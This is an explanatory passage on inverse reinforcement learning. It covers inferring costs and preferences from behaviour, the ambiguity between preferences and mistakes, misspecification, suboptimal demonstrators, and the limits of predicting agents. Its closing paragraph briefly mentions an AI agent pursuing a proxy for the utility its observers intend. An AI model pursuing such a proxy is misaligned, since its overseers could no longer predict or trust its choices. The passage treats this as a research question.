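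Using a freer target was a good way to separate the candidate costs. Comparing the mix with its parts gives weaker evidence, because a weighted sum includes each single feature as a special case and so can't fit the same data worse. Testing predictions for new targets or loads would be fairer. The result also covers only average trajectories and a particular list of candidates, so it supports a mixed cost more strongly than it supports any exact ratio.

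In a 2010 walking study, Mombaur's group fitted a cost that combined walking time, accelerations and a term for facing the goal, then used it to plan human-like paths for a humanoid robot. The result is useful for robotics, but it is weak evidence about what the walkers' bodies minimise, since the cost describes the path and leaves out the legs. Someone carrying a heavy rucksack may well choose a different path, and a cost without a term for muscular effort could not predict the change.

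A person's true weights are unknown, so researchers studying people have to rely on how well the recovered weights predict behavior. In a simulation, they can compare the recovered weights with the true ones, which is why Rebula and colleagues generated their walking data from known costs. If a method fails in such a simulation, there is little reason to trust the weights it infers for a real walker, but success shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold.

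### Preferences or mistakes

All the checks so far assume a rule that connects the cost to the behaviour, such as exact optimality or maximum entropy. Changing that rule can change the sign of a recovered weight, as the overshooting hand with K = 1.5 shows. If the person plans perfectly, the weights are 4.5 on distance and −1 on effort, so the person enjoys effort. If the person wrongly believes that each command moves the hand only half as far as it does, weights of 9 on distance and 1 on effort also make K = 1.5 the best plan, because the person expects it to close 75 per cent of the gap. The same recording therefore fits both a person who likes effort and one who dislikes it but underestimates how far each command moves the hand.

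Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, turn this into a general argument. They describe an agent by a reward and a planner, where the planner is whatever process turns the reward into a policy. Any policy fits at least three descriptions:

- The agent is perfectly rational, and its reward is for doing exactly what it does.
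- The agent is perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst action, and its reward is the negative of that one.
- The agent has no preferences, and its planner simply produces the policy.

A preference for simplicity gives no reason to choose a sensible description of a person. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program for it. Any reward and planner together generate the policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of the three descriptions above needs only that program plus a few fixed lines, so all three are about as simple as any description can be. A sensible description must also specify which of the person's actions are mistakes, which takes extra information.

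The argument starts from the agent's complete policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise, so recording people in more environments can't answer it. More environments did resolve the ambiguity about potentials, but only because we had already assumed how people plan hand movements.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst must add assumptions about what counts as a mistake. The analyst might assume that people who express regret were acting against their preferences. People seem to understand one another through many shared assumptions of this kind, which they rarely state. The result shows that neither behaviour nor simplicity can supply such assumptions, but not that reasonable ones fail. For the overshooting hand, the analyst could ask the person where they expected the hand to stop. If they said it would stop short of the cup, and we trusted their report,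 this would support the explanation that they held a false belief.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data. This required either giving the algorithm some tasks with known rewards or assuming that the demonstrator was close to optimal. Learning the planner sometimes gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias did, but the learned planner was an approximation, and its errors outweighed the gain. They recommend a middle course that uses what psychologists already know about human biases.

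### Slightly wrong models and imperfect demonstrators

An analyst may have roughly the right model of the person but get a detail wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors are harmless. If choice probabilities rise exponentially with long-run value, a wrong noise level only rescales the inferred reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics can change the ranking under all the standard behavioural models they study.

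For example, if the hand grasps the cup with probability 0.8 at each step, its behavior fits either a reward of 15.9 and a discount factor of 0.9, or a reward of 3.0 and a discount factor of 0.5. If an obstacle then adds a cost of 5 to each grasp, the first model predicts a grasp probability of 0.68 per step, and the second predicts 0.11. An analyst who can't measure the discount factor separately should report both predictions.

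A different approach replaces the detailed noise model with a limit on how badly each person performs. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assign each demonstrator a bound ε on the excess cost of their behaviour and keep only the costs that satisfy every bound.

Suppose one person always makes the slow reach and another always makes the fast one, with totals as before: (2, 3) for slow, (3, 2) for medium and (6, 1) for fast. The weights sum to one, and the weighted total of each person's reach may exceed the lowest by at most 0.5. The weight on effort must then be at least 0.25 to allow the slow reach and at most 0.375 to allow the fast one. Throughout this range the medium reach is best, although neither person ever made it. With a bound of 0.2, no weights allow both reaches. With a bound of 1, the range runs from 0.17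 to 0.5 and includes weights that favour the fast reach.

The result therefore depends heavily on the bounds and on the assumption that both people share one cost. Without that assumption, an analyst could equally conclude that one person wants to save effort and the other time. Kim and colleagues prove that demonstrators who are all far from optimal can still reveal the right set of rewards, but the theorem requires bounds close to the demonstrators' actual shortfalls and enough variety in what they do well. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data.

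Their experiments are consistent with this. On a 20 by 20 grid with 20 useful portals, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. Under a maximum-entropy fit, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that fit treats common behaviour as good and most demonstrators walked past most portals.

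A second experiment used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and five demonstrators, each able to use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model ranked the correct answer above a slightly wrong one in 64 per cent of cases with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The maximum-entropy fit averaged 32 per cent, worse than guessing. In both experiments the demonstrators shared one goal and differed only in skill, which may not be true of people.

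### Inferring human values and predicting agents

Russell, who posed the reward-inference problem in 1998, has since proposed building AI systems that are uncertain about what people want and learn it partly from their behaviour. The results above don't rule this out, but they rule out a system that works out human values without further assumptions, however much behaviour it observes. Someone has to decide which actions count as mistakes, and the inferred values depend on that decision. If a person gambles every evening, one model infers a love of gambling and another infers a habit that the person would like to break.

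Stated preferences, corrections and answers to well-chosen questions can help separate such models, though each requires its own assumptions about how people produce it. A system should also keep considering several explanations for as long as the evidence permits, because costs that agree perfectly on past behaviour can lead to opposite actions in a new situation, as in the example of the barrier beside the cup. A capable system may create many new situations.

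Even a correct account of what an agent wants may not be enough to predict its actions, because they also depend on its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an observer who has far more information than inverse reinforcement learning usually provides. The observer sees the agent's decisions and utility, and knows that the agent maximises expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the original environment. The observer does not know the agent's causal model, which is its account of why those effects occur.

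In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Treatment 0 succeeds in 40 per cent of patients overall and treatment 1 in 60 per cent. A second variable, related to blood pressure, is high in 40 per cent of patients. The AI then has to treat patients in whom another drug has set this variable to high. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on every observation so far. Under one, treatment 1 would now succeed in 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 in 20 per cent. Under the other, treatment 1 would succeed in 40 per cent and treatment 0 in 80 per cent. The models differ in whether the variable itself affects recovery or only accompanies a hidden trait that does. An observer can't tell which model the AI uses, so can't predict its choice.

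Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule a decision out. With two treatments, a yes-or-no outcome and no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out treatment 0 if

P₁(high reading and success) + P₀(high reading and failure) > 1,

where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities observed under each treatment. In the example the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the observer can't. If 90 per cent of patients already had high readings, and among them treatment 1 succeeded in 80 per cent of cases and treatment 0 in 20 per cent, the sum would be 1.44, and the AI would certainly choose treatment 1. Prediction works when the new situation was already common in the old data.

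Observing the agent in several environments tightens these bounds, much as the barrier narrowed the set of costs. If the observer and the agent know only that some part of the environment will change, not how, behaviour can't rule out any decision. The bounds widen when the agent pursues a proxy for the observed utility, and become uninformative if nothing is known about how the proxy relates to that utility. Some of the agent's beliefs stay hidden even in the original environment. For example, behaviour can't show whether an agent believes that its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group.
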